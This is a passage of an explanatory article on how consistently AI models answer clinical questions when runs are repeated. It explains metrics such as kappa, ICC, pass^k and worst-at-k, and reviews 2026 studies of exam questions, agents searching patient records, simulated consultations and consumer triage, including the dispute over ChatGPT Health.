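The best current models make almost no errors on ordinary exam questions. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in October 2026 on 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's specialist training exam. It answered 171 correctly in both Spanish and English. The answer key for the question it missed is more than a decade old and may no longer match current practice. GPT-4 had scored 93.7% on an earlier version of the same set in 2023.

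At least one model family has also stopped making the timeline error in the cough case. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the case in September 2025, and six months later Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it every time. But Polevikov reports that ChatGPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5-Plus did worse than their predecessors. All 13 models in that round predate GPT-6.

Current models still have trouble rejecting every option on a list. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) recommended repeating the test by Bedi and colleagues on newer models, and Madrid-García and colleagues ran a similar test. They used 70 diagnostic cases, most of them published reports of rare diseases and conditions that mimic them, with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses each. In 18 cases the correct diagnosis was not on the list, so the right answer was an added option, "None of the above". GPT-6 Sol never chose it. GPT-6 Luna, which ran in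 a mode that returns a probability for each option instead of text, chose it in four of the 18. Laya, a small model, chose it in nine, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was on the list.

This was a harder test than the one in 2025. The options came from diagnoses that other AI systems had proposed for the same cases, so the 18 cases were those in which none of those systems had found the answer. The instruction also asked which option was the most likely diagnosis, which may make a model less likely to choose none. The result therefore does not show that GPT-6 Sol would lose 30 points on Bedi and colleagues' questions. It does show that a model with near-perfect exam scores can completely fail to reject a list of wrong diagnoses. A clinician who asks a model to choose among three suspected conditions relies on it to reject all three if they are wrong.

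Models still do much worse without answer options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 exam questions in September 2026, first with the options and then without. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Part of the drop comes from the format, because options show what kind of answer is expected, and physicians would presumably score lower without them too. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) converted closed questions to open ones and found 20 AI answers that depended on a different but valid reading of the question.

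Nananukul and Kejriwal tested a simpler possibility, that the models had memorized the exams. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. But every model answered most of the questions (56% to 71%) correctly without being able to reconstruct them. Accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct, which suggests that memory helps somewhat, although those questions may also have been easier. The test is indirect, since a model can work out a question from distinctive options without having seen it.

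The gap also shows up in how models reach a diagnosis. The US hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 published cases, giving them information in stages, as a doctor would get it. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but every one of them failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. When a patient's early symptoms point to the wrong disease, an adequate list would keep the right one under consideration.

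Current models still make intermittent errors. Madrid-García and colleagues ran every question three times. With its reasoning set to medium, GPT-6 Sol gave the same choice each time on all of the exam questions. It changed its answer between runs on six of the 52 diagnostic cases that had a correct option, although each run scored 40 out of 52.

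## How consistency is measured

A model can get the same total score on repeated runs while giving different answers, as GPT-6 Sol did, so researchers have to compare the runs case by case. They can do this in many ways, and the same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the method.

For example, two hypothetical systems might each decide correctly whether a patient needs emergency care on 90% of runs. System A's errors are all systematic, so it is wrong about the same 10% of patients every time. System B's errors are all intermittent, so it has a 10% chance of being wrong about any given patient on each run.

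### Counting disagreements

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of cases in which every run gave the same answer. System A scores 100%. System B scores about 59%, because its five runs agree when all are right (0.9⁵, or 59%) or all are wrong (0.1⁵, or 0.001%).

The share of cases on which the model diverged at least once depends heavily on the number of runs. With a 10% chance of failure per run, System B diverges on 41% of cases over five runs (1 − 0.9⁵), 65% over ten and 88% over twenty, even though the system is the same. This figure is therefore not comparable between studies that used different numbers of runs.

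The flip rate avoids the problem. It is the share of repeat runs whose answer differs from that of a reference run, usually the first. On a single case, it therefore depends on which run came first. For System B, it is 10% when the first run was right and 90% when it was wrong, with an average of 18% when weighted by how often each occurs. Counting flips from the most common answer instead gives about 10% for the same system, so a paper has to define its reference.

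Pairwise disagreement needs no reference, because it uses every pair of runs. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) gives the formula for agreement on one case:

agreement = Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where n is the number of runs and n꜀ the number that gave answer c. If four runs of five answer yes and one answers no, agreement is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / 20, or 0.6, and disagreement is 0.4. Averaged over many cases, System B's disagreement is 18% however many runs the tester makes.

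In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) measured consistency as the share of runs that gave the most common answer for each case. This measure is easy to explain, but even random answers can score high. A model choosing between two answers with equal probability would average about 69% over five runs. The researchers ran two emergency triage tools 20 times on each of 40 cases. One tool assigned the same urgency level to each case on every run, while the other averaged 85% consistency. In a separate test on 10,030 cases, the perfectly consistent tool was right less often (43% against 57%) and underestimated patients' urgency more than twice as often.

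None of these measures depends on whether the answers are correct, so System A gets a perfect score on all of them, as would a model that always answered "no".

### Agreement beyond chance

Two runs can agree by luck, especially if the model gives one answer most of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa compares the observed agreement between runs (Pₒ) with the agreement expected if the answers were randomly shuffled among the patients (Pₑ). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two runs.

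Kappa varies with the share of patients who need emergency care, even when System B's error rate stays at 10% and any two of its runs agree 82% of the time. If half the patients need emergency care, B answers yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. This is "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale. If only 5% of patients need emergency care, B answers yes on 14% of runs, chance agreement rises to 0.76, and kappa falls to 0.25, which is "fair" on the same scale. If every patient needs emergency care, kappa is exactly 0.

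Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) showed five models 50 wrist X-rays, all with fractures, five times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a fracture only once in 250 answers, but its kappa was about zero because observed agreement and chance agreement were both 0.992. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite problem, much like System A, when asked whether the fracture extended into the joint. Its kappa was 0.78, but it was right only 52% of the time, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 62%.

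One remedy is the prevalence-adjusted kappa, 2Pₒ − 1, which *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports beside ordinary kappa. It is 0.64 for System B whatever the mix of patients, and about 0.98 for Gemini's fracture detection. But it drops the correction for chance agreement, which was the reason for using kappa, so a model that answers "no" for nearly every patient scores close to 1 again. A simpler remedy is to publish kappa together with how often the model gave each answer, as *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* recommends after finding the paradox in heart tracings. Readers can then see whether a low kappa comes from unstable answers or from an unbalanced set of cases.

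### Numerical scores

When the output is a number, such as a risk score, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between runs of the same case)

The ICC is close to 1 when the differences between patients are large compared with the differences between runs. The formula also works for yes-or-no answers if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If half the patients need emergency care, System B averages 0.9 for one half and 0.1 for the other. The variance between patients is then 0.16 and the variance between runs is 0.09, so the ICC is 0.64, the same as kappa.

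A second version of the ICC applies to the average of several runs and gives much higher values because averaging reduces noise. With five runs, the variance between runs shrinks to 0.09 / 5 = 0.018, and System B's ICC rises to 0.90. The single-run ICC is the appropriate measure when a patient gets only one answer.

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (2026), Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues had four models grade 122 case summaries by medical students, five times each. With the simplest prompt, the small model Mistral 7B had an ICC of 0.88 but a kappa of only 0.32. The use of an average-of-five ICC probably explains much of this gap, since converting 0.88 to a single run gives about 0.59. Most of the remaining gap could come from near misses, because kappa treats a 1 and a 2 as plain disagreement while the ICC counts them as close.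 Stadler and colleagues suggest that such gaps come from a systematic offset in how the models use the scale, but an offset that is the same on every run would not make the runs disagree.

The ICC is also misleading when a model's scores barely differ from case to case. In *Same child, different risk*, seven models scored the causes of childhood obesity in six domains, three times each. DeepSeek gave nearly the same score in every domain, so small changes between runs outweighed the differences between domains, and its ICC was −0.40, the lowest of the seven. Studies can guard against this by also reporting how many points a score typically changes between runs.

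### The chance that every run succeeds

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that combines consistency with correctness. They were testing customer service agents, which have to handle the same request properly for every customer. Their measure, pass^k, is the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged across tasks. If a model gets a case right with probability p, then for that case

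pass^k = pᵏ

System A is right on all five runs for 90% of patients and wrong on all five for the rest, so its pass^5, the probability that all five runs are right, is 0.90. System B has an independent 90% chance of being right on each run for every patient, so its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If five patients with the same presentation each consult System B, there is a 59% chance that all five get the right answer.

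An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where automated tests can identify a program that works. System B's pass@5 is 99.999%, which would be reassuring only if the clinician could tell which of the five answers were correct.

| Runs per case | B diverges at least once | Pairs of B's runs that disagree | B right on every run | A right on every run |
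|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 12% | 90% |

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a model is right on nine runs of ten, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 126 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 0.50. It is tempting to compute 0.9⁵ = 0.59 instead. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut is too high on average, because it amounts to drawing the same run more than once. It is a worse mistake to raise the overall accuracy to the power k. That gives 0.59 for both systems and erases the difference between them.

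The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists ways they may not be, such as a shared cache. A server that returned stored answers would make System B look like System A. For agents that act, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that earlier attempts must leave nothing behind for later ones. An agent that orders a blood test on its first run may find the order already in the chart on its second, so the tester has to reset the record before each run.

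### The expected worst score

For pass^k every failure is the same, whether the model forgot to mention a follow-up visit or recommended a lethal dose. Worst-at-k uses graded scores instead. It is the expected lowest score among k runs drawn at random from the n available:

worst-at-k = Σ s₍ᵢ₎ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where s₍₁₎ is the lowest score, s₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. Suppose a model's advice scores 1.0 on nine runs and 0.2 on the tenth. The mean is 0.92. Half of all draws of five include the bad run, so worst-at-5 is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.60, and worst-at-10 is 0.2. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the result is the same as pass^k.

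Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to medicine in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*. They chose 60 of 2,069 open-ended clinical questions and collected ten answers to each from six models, all now outdated. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 with one to three answers, but about 0.4 with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds of their scores by ten answers. MedGPT, which comes from a company that employs several of the researchers, did best but lost about a third of its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 0.1 with ten answers.

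That last figure is weak evidence of inconsistency, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored very low on average in this test. Worst-at-k reflects both the quality of a model's answers and how much they vary, and only the drop from k = 1 separates the two. Grading mistakes can also distort the measure, because a good answer unfairly given a low score becomes the worst of the ten. The grader here was DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models under test.

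### The framework of Shyr and colleagues

All the measures so far need a category or a score, but clinical models mostly write prose. Shyr and colleagues proposed four measures that work directly on free text and on the probabilities the model uses to generate it. Two measure repeatability with the same prompt, and two measure reproducibility across five prompts that ask for different styles of reasoning, such as listing the possible diagnoses or updating probabilities as evidence comes in. They ran three models (ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B) 100 times on each of 608 cases with each prompt, at temperature 0.5, producing 912,000 answers.

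Semantic repeatability relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The score averages this over all pairs of the R runs and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

semantic repeatability = ½ × [1 + 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵣ, eₛ)]

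where eᵣ and eₛ are the embeddings of two runs.

Internal repeatability measures how certain the model was of each token. At every position, the 30 most probable tokens have an entropy, H = −Σ π log₂ π, where π is each token's probability. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and log₂ 30, about 4.9, when all 30 are equally likely. With H̄ as the average over all positions and runs,

internal repeatability = 1 − H̄ / log₂ 30

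For semantic reproducibility, Shyr and colleagues average the embeddings of all 100 answers to each prompt, then compare the averages:

semantic reproducibility = ½ × [1 + mean of cos(ēₚ, ē_q) over all pairs of prompts]

Internal reproducibility compares the average entropy under each prompt:

internal reproducibility = 1 − (mean of |H̄ₚ − H̄_q| over all pairs of prompts) / log₂ 30

The evidence that these scores do not track diagnostic accuracy is limited. The comparison covered only ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, and it relied on physicians' judgments of ChatGPT-4's answers from an earlier study, not of the 100 new answers. One exception was the prompt for intuitive reasoning, where internal repeatability was higher on cases the model had diagnosed correctly.

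There is good reason to suspect that the score used by Shyr and colleagues also fails to track accuracy because it changes too little when the diagnosis changes. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" under three embedding models. Rescaled as above, these become 0.90 to 0.98, which would indicate nearly perfect repeatability for two opposite findings. Shyr and colleagues used a different embedding model, so the size of the problem in their data is unknown. But they also removed filler words such as "an" and "the" before scoring, and many standard lists of such words include "no" and "not". A dose change from 5 mg to 50 mg would probably also move the score very little in a long answer.

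Entropy has a different weakness. It measures uncertainty within a run rather than differences between runs. The model described earlier names pulmonary embolism on 27% of runs and pneumonia on the rest. If that choice is the only uncertain token in a 300-token answer, its entropy is 0.84, the average over the answer is 0.0028, and internal repeatability is 0.9994. Yet two runs would name different diagnoses 39% of the time. A model that varied between synonyms at every word but never changed its diagnosis would have much lower internal repeatability.

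The reproducibility scores can miss even more. If a model diagnosed pneumonia every time under one prompt and embolism every time under another, with equal certainty, its internal reproducibility would be a perfect 1. Semantic reproducibility averages the runs before comparing prompts, so System B, which is wrong equally often under every prompt, would score almost perfectly. Llama 3.2-1B, by far the smallest of the three models, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets of cases. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a small model adapts less to the wording of a prompt. It may also produce similar generic text whatever the prompt.

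### Comparing what an answer tells someone to do

Measures of wording and meaning can give very different results for the same set of answers. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026), five small models each answered 100 consumer health questions ten times at temperature 0.2. On average, only 11% to 26% of a model's runs matched its most common text for a question, but the average semantic similarity between runs was 0.94 to 0.97. Buskila concludes that the models were mostly paraphrasing themselves.

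The model's answers may have been consistent, but the similarity score is weak evidence of it. The score was also 0.84 to 0.85 when Buskila compared each model's answers with the reference answers, although a grading model rated some sets of answers at only about 0.45 out of 1 for correctness and safety. Poor answers can therefore score almost as high as perfect paraphrases. In one case, MedGemma named the wrong gene as the cause of an inherited bone disorder, yet its answer shared more words with the reference than a correct answer did.

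A better comparison looks at the parts of an answer that a reader would act on. For example, two answers about an adult with a severe allergic reaction might both recommend 0.5 mg of adrenaline, one into the thigh muscle and the other into a vein, where that dose can set off a dangerous heart rhythm. The texts are almost identical, but if a tester extracts the drug, dose, route, urgency and follow-up from each, three or four items match and the route does not. The tester can then calculate pairwise disagreement or kappa for each item. It helps to count omissions separately from contradictions, because failing to mention an allergy is a different fault from saying there is none. The tester should also decide beforehand which differences are harmless, such as rounding a dose to the nearest tablet.

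The scoring rules in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues come close to this. Physicians wrote criteria for each case and weighted them from 1 to 5. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights 5, 4 and 3, an answer that meets only the first scores 5/12, or 0.42. For absolute contraindications, such as codeine for a child, the score is all or nothing. Measuring consistency, though, requires keeping the result for each criterion separate, because very different answers can get the same score. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first criterion and one that meets only the other two both score 0.5, although they meet none of the same criteria.

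### When a model does the grading

Physicians can't feasibly read hundreds of thousands of answers, so another language model often grades them, but its verdicts also vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly chose the better of two fixed answers to 29 questions, none of them specifically clinical. The verdict flipped about 14% of the time on average. On many questions it never flipped, while on others the verdicts were split almost evenly between the two answers.

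This grading noise looks the same as inconsistency in the model being tested. If a grader misjudges 7.6% of answers at random, two gradings of the same answer will differ 14% of the time. System A's measured pass^5 would then be 0.61 instead of 0.90, about what System B would get from a perfect grader, and System B's would fall to 0.42. Real grading errors cluster on certain questions, so the distortion would be uneven, but it always makes a stable system look less stable.

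A noisy grader can still rank models well, because errors average out over many answers. In *WHBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded answers about women's health as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They gave the same label only 51.6% of the time (kappa 0.238), but ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlation 0.916). This level of agreement is enough to rank models, but not to tell whether one model's answer to one patient changed from one day to another.

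Repeated grading helps with the random part of a grader's error. Buskila had the grader score a sample of answers five times, and the ICC was 0.94 on one question set but 0.69 on the other, which was about medication. Heerschap and colleagues graded every output seven times with GPT-5.2 and took the median, but its ratings correlated only weakly with clinicians' ratings (about 0.19 on average). A median cannot correct a grader that is consistently wrong. In the study by Stadler and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost exactly the same grades on all five runs, but at best 71% of them matched the experts' grades. Testers therefore need to regrade a fixed set of answers to measure a grader's noise, and have physicians grade a sample to measure its bias.

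### What a study should report

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that papers on AI agents too often rely on a single run and too rarely report the number of runs. The number of runs affects how likely a study is to detect errors. If a model gets a case wrong 10% of the time, five runs will show no errors 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

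The meaning of a consistency figure also depends on the test dates, model version and settings. Stadler and colleagues report the exact version of each model, the months of testing and the temperature. They also report that all five runs in each condition took place within one or two hours, so their figures measure repeatability, not stability over weeks. Güler and colleagues used public websites, so they could report only the product names, the month and their lack of control over the settings. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mental health conversations, identifies each result by supplier, model version, prompt, reasoning setting and run. It also fixes the version of the grader so that a change in grading is not mistaken for a change in the model.

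Intervals are where repeated runs most often mislead. Five runs on each of 100 patients produce 500 answers, but they do not amount to 500 patients. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average accuracy as

variance = (τ² + w / N) / M

where M is the number of cases, N the number of runs per case, τ² the variance of the success rates between cases, and w the average variance between runs of one case. For System A, τ² is 0.09 and w is 0, so the standard error is 3 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. For System B the values are reversed, and the standard error is 1.3 points. Treating all 500 answers as separate patients gives 1.3 points for both, which makes A's interval less than half as wide as it should be. More runs would not narrow A's true interval at all, while more patients would. Güler and colleagues pooled their runs in this way and warn readers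 to treat the intervals as descriptive. Buskila avoided the problem by resampling whole questions, with all ten answers to each kept together.

Buskila's software also stores every raw answer before scoring. A table of the number of correct runs for each case would be enough for a reader to calculate pass^k for any k up to the number of runs, and to distinguish a system like System A from one like System B.

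## What repeated trials on clinical tasks have found

Repeated trials in 2026 on exam questions, hospital records and clinical orders found many changes between runs that were not visible in the scores. The share of answers that changed ranged from none on some exam tests to every order placed by one small agent.

### Exam questions

In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (October 2026), Freyer, Glauert and colleagues gave each of 13 decision models 1,273 US medical exam questions three times. A decision model picks one of the options it receives and returns a probability for each, but writes no text.

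GPT-6 Luna Decisions, Clef, Clef Flash and Decider V1.1 27B made the same choice on all three runs for 100% of questions. Solar Decide was the least consistent, at 92.3%. It changed its choice on 98 questions, but its number of correct answers stayed between 1,048 and 1,054.

The models with perfect agreement also repeated their mistakes. Clef Flash got 335 questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer to each all three times. Kev 4B had the lowest accuracy, 67.7%, and changed its choice on only two questions. These models are internet services that may return stored answers, so the figures describe the service rather than the model alone.

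JEV 1.13's probabilities were less stable than its choices. It made the same choice three times on 1,249 questions but returned the same four probabilities on only 568. This could matter to a hospital that accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and sends the rest to a clinician. As Freyer and colleagues point out, the same answer could get 0.89 on one run and 0.91 on the next, and only the first would reach a clinician. JEV's probability for its chosen answer changed by about 0.015 on average, so the problem is mostly limited to answers near the cutoff.

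The study tested 15 configurations of ordinary chat models, but each answered the questions only once, so the 92.3% to 100% range does not cover them. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol on its low reasoning setting, got 96.9% right. A second run with the same accuracy would agree with the first on at least 93.7% of questions, even if the two runs never missed the same one, because each would miss only about 3.1%. High agreement on an exam that a model has nearly mastered is therefore weak evidence of consistency on harder work. GPT-6 Sol, for example, was fully consistent on the rheumatology exam but not on the diagnostic cases.

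### Searching patient records

*ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to find the relevant facts themselves in the de-identified records of real hospital patients, rather than being given them in an exam question. The agent receives a patient identifier, a cutoff time and 22 tools for searching tables, reading notes and analyzing chest X-rays. It usually searches for five to ten rounds and can use each result to choose its next query. Some questions ask for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the patient will die in the hospital, and others ask for a list, such as the drugs that clinicians will prescribe next.

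The study scored answers with F1, which balances two proportions: how much of the model's list is correct, and how much of the correct list the model found. If a patient has six recorded conditions and the model lists four, three of them correct, the proportions are 0.75 and 0.50, and

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1,800 questions about text records and 989 that also involved X-rays, five times each. Its total F1 stayed between 59.3 and 59.6 on the text questions and between 61.9 and 62.9 on the X-ray questions. But all five answers were identical on only 70.8% of the text questions and 29.7% of the X-ray questions.

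The X-ray figure understates the model's consistency. Many of those answers were free text, so "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" would count as different. The model got the same F1 on all five runs for 70.5% of the X-ray questions, so more than half of the changed answers did not affect the score. Some of these were rewordings, and others were probably different answers that were equally wrong.

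The text figure may hide some variation, because 720 of the 1,800 questions had yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for change. If those answers had never changed, the model would have given five identical answers to only about 51% of the other 1,080 questions, most of which asked for lists of diagnoses, drugs, tests or procedures. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some yes-or-no answers presumably changed too.

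Wu and colleagues conclude that the runs agree closely, and the agreement is close enough for comparing two systems. The agent beat a version that was given preselected evidence, and it did so in all five runs on both sets of questions. A clinician who relies on one answer about one patient has more reason to worry. In one case, the agent found that a patient had been taking a blood thinner and had a CT scan on order. It looked up the scan report, which showed a large brain bleed, and correctly predicted a drug that reverses blood thinners. A version that had to choose all its searches in advance never opened the report and predicted the blood thinner itself, which could have made the bleed worse. Those were two different systems, but an agent that skips one search in one run could make the same mistake.

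Because of the cost, the study repeated its runs with only one model.

### Online consultations

In a consultation, the evidence also depends on what the patient says. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates online consultations based on published case reports and teaching cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the patient from a script with the medical facts, the patient's worries and a list of things to bring up. The agent under test plays the doctor, who asks questions, opens documents, records orders, referrals and follow-up plans, and then writes a clinical note. A consultation passes only if the clinical decisions, communication and tool use are all acceptable.

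In November 2026, the study reported three complete trials of five configurations, each on up to 540 text-only cases. The table gives the average pass rate and the standard deviation between trials, in percentage points.

| Model and reasoning setting | Whole consultation | Use of tools | Communication | Clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 21.1 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 1.1 | 87.3 ± 0.9 | 28.7 ± 1.0 |
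| GPT-6 Astra, max | 20.4 ± 0.2 | 89.4 ± 0.9 | 87.2 ± 1.7 | 26.7 ± 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 17.5 ± 0.4 | 54.9 ± 0.8 | 85.3 ± 1.1 | 37.4 ± 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 21.1 ± 1.8 | 67.6 ± 2.3 | 87.2 ± 2.7 | 33.4 ± 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 9.7 ± 1.3 | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 76.2 ± 2.0 | 36.2 ± 0.3 |

Zhu and colleagues describe these results as generally stable. The totals are stable, but that is almost no evidence that results for individual patients are consistent. If every consultation had the same 21% chance of passing on each trial, the standard deviation of the total over 540 cases would be only about 1.8 percentage points (√(0.21 × 0.79 / 540) ≈ 0.018). The observed standard deviations for the whole consultation are between 0.2 and 1.8 points. Totals this steady could come from an agent that passes the same cases every time or from one whose result on each case is close to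 random. Telling these apart would require comparing the three trials case by case.

Some of the variation also comes from the language models that grade the consultations. When the study graded the same transcripts three times, for four of the doctor models, 90.2% to 94.0% of consultations got the same overall verdict each time. The verdict on the rest changed even though nothing in the consultation had. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the high setting, regrading alone moved the total by a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about as much as holding all the consultations again. (The regraded set also included cases with images, so the two figures are not an exact match.)

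The reasoning setting had a much larger effect than repetition. Changing it from high to max raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate by almost 13 points on tool use and lowered it by 4 points on clinical decisions. A clinic that tested the model at one setting and used it at another would be relying on the wrong results.

Much of the change in tool use seems to come from the clinical notes. In the study's main comparison, which included cases with images, 70% of the notes had the required structure on the high setting and 86% on max. This check covers whether each of 18 fields has the right type of content, in the right place and format. It does not compare notes across trials, so it cannot show whether two notes about the same patient would mention the same findings.

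### The dispute over consumer triage

In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions launched the month before, on triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care. They ran 60 written cases under 16 conditions each, for 960 responses, and compared the responses with urgency levels that three physicians had assigned independently. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than the physicians did (under-triage) and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. According to a summary from Mount Sinai, it handled textbook emergencies correctly. The American Academy of Family Physicians covered the study in its article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

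The 52% figure rests on very few cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found only four cases in the published data for which the emergency department was the sole accepted answer. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. One case in each pair includes measurements, and the other gives only symptoms. Each case was tested under 16 conditions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender, and 33 of the 64 responses were not urgent enough. This overall rate averages two very different results, since ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32.

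The original prompts also looked more like an exam than a patient's message. The model had to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information given, ask no questions and state its confidence. To find out how much this mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 cases in their standard versions on six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used four formats, running each case twice in three of them and once in the other. Two language models graded the free-text answers by converting them into letters. The table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department, and gives both counts where the graders disagreed.

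| Case | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
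| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

With the original prompt, the models under-triaged emergencies in 17% of responses. The rate was 50%, close to the original study's headline figure, when they read a message in a patient's words and answered freely. It fell to 21% when they had to answer the same message with a letter. Accuracy across all 60 cases changed much less, from 78.7% to 84.4%, so the format mattered most for the emergencies.

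Much of the difference comes from the scale, which has no level between seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C) and going to the emergency department now (D). For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached, so they often recorded C. They also disagreed with each other. In the same six answers to the original wording, one grader counted a single emergency recommendation and the other counted five.

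A physician who reviewed a small sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and disagreed with the benchmark's assessment that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. This is one physician's opinion, however, and the difference between "today" and "now" can matter to someone with ketoacidosis. The model also generated a new answer for each format, so the experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

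In an earlier experiment in the same paper, five models were each given an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it answered freely. GPT-5.2's count rose from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 6 to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 25 runs in both formats. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro was perfectly repeatable within each format, a tester who used only one would have reported either complete failure or complete success, however many times they repeated the test.

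Free text improved triage in the earlier experiment but worsened it in the later one. In the first version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues included only the earlier experiment and took it as evidence that natural conversation improves triage. They now say that this does not hold in general. The earlier experiment used cases written by language models and changed several things at once, while the later one used the original cases and controlled the changes more closely.

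The replication does not refute the original study, because it did not test ChatGPT Health and used only the standard version of each case, not all 16. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in their standard versions, so the 17% should be compared with 25%, not 52%. The version used can greatly affect a model's recommendation. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of the two symptom-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions.

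Neither study measured what happens when a patient replies. About 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model did not yet have, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% included a question for the patient. A single-message test has to grade these first replies as if they were the final advice.

### Orders placed by agents

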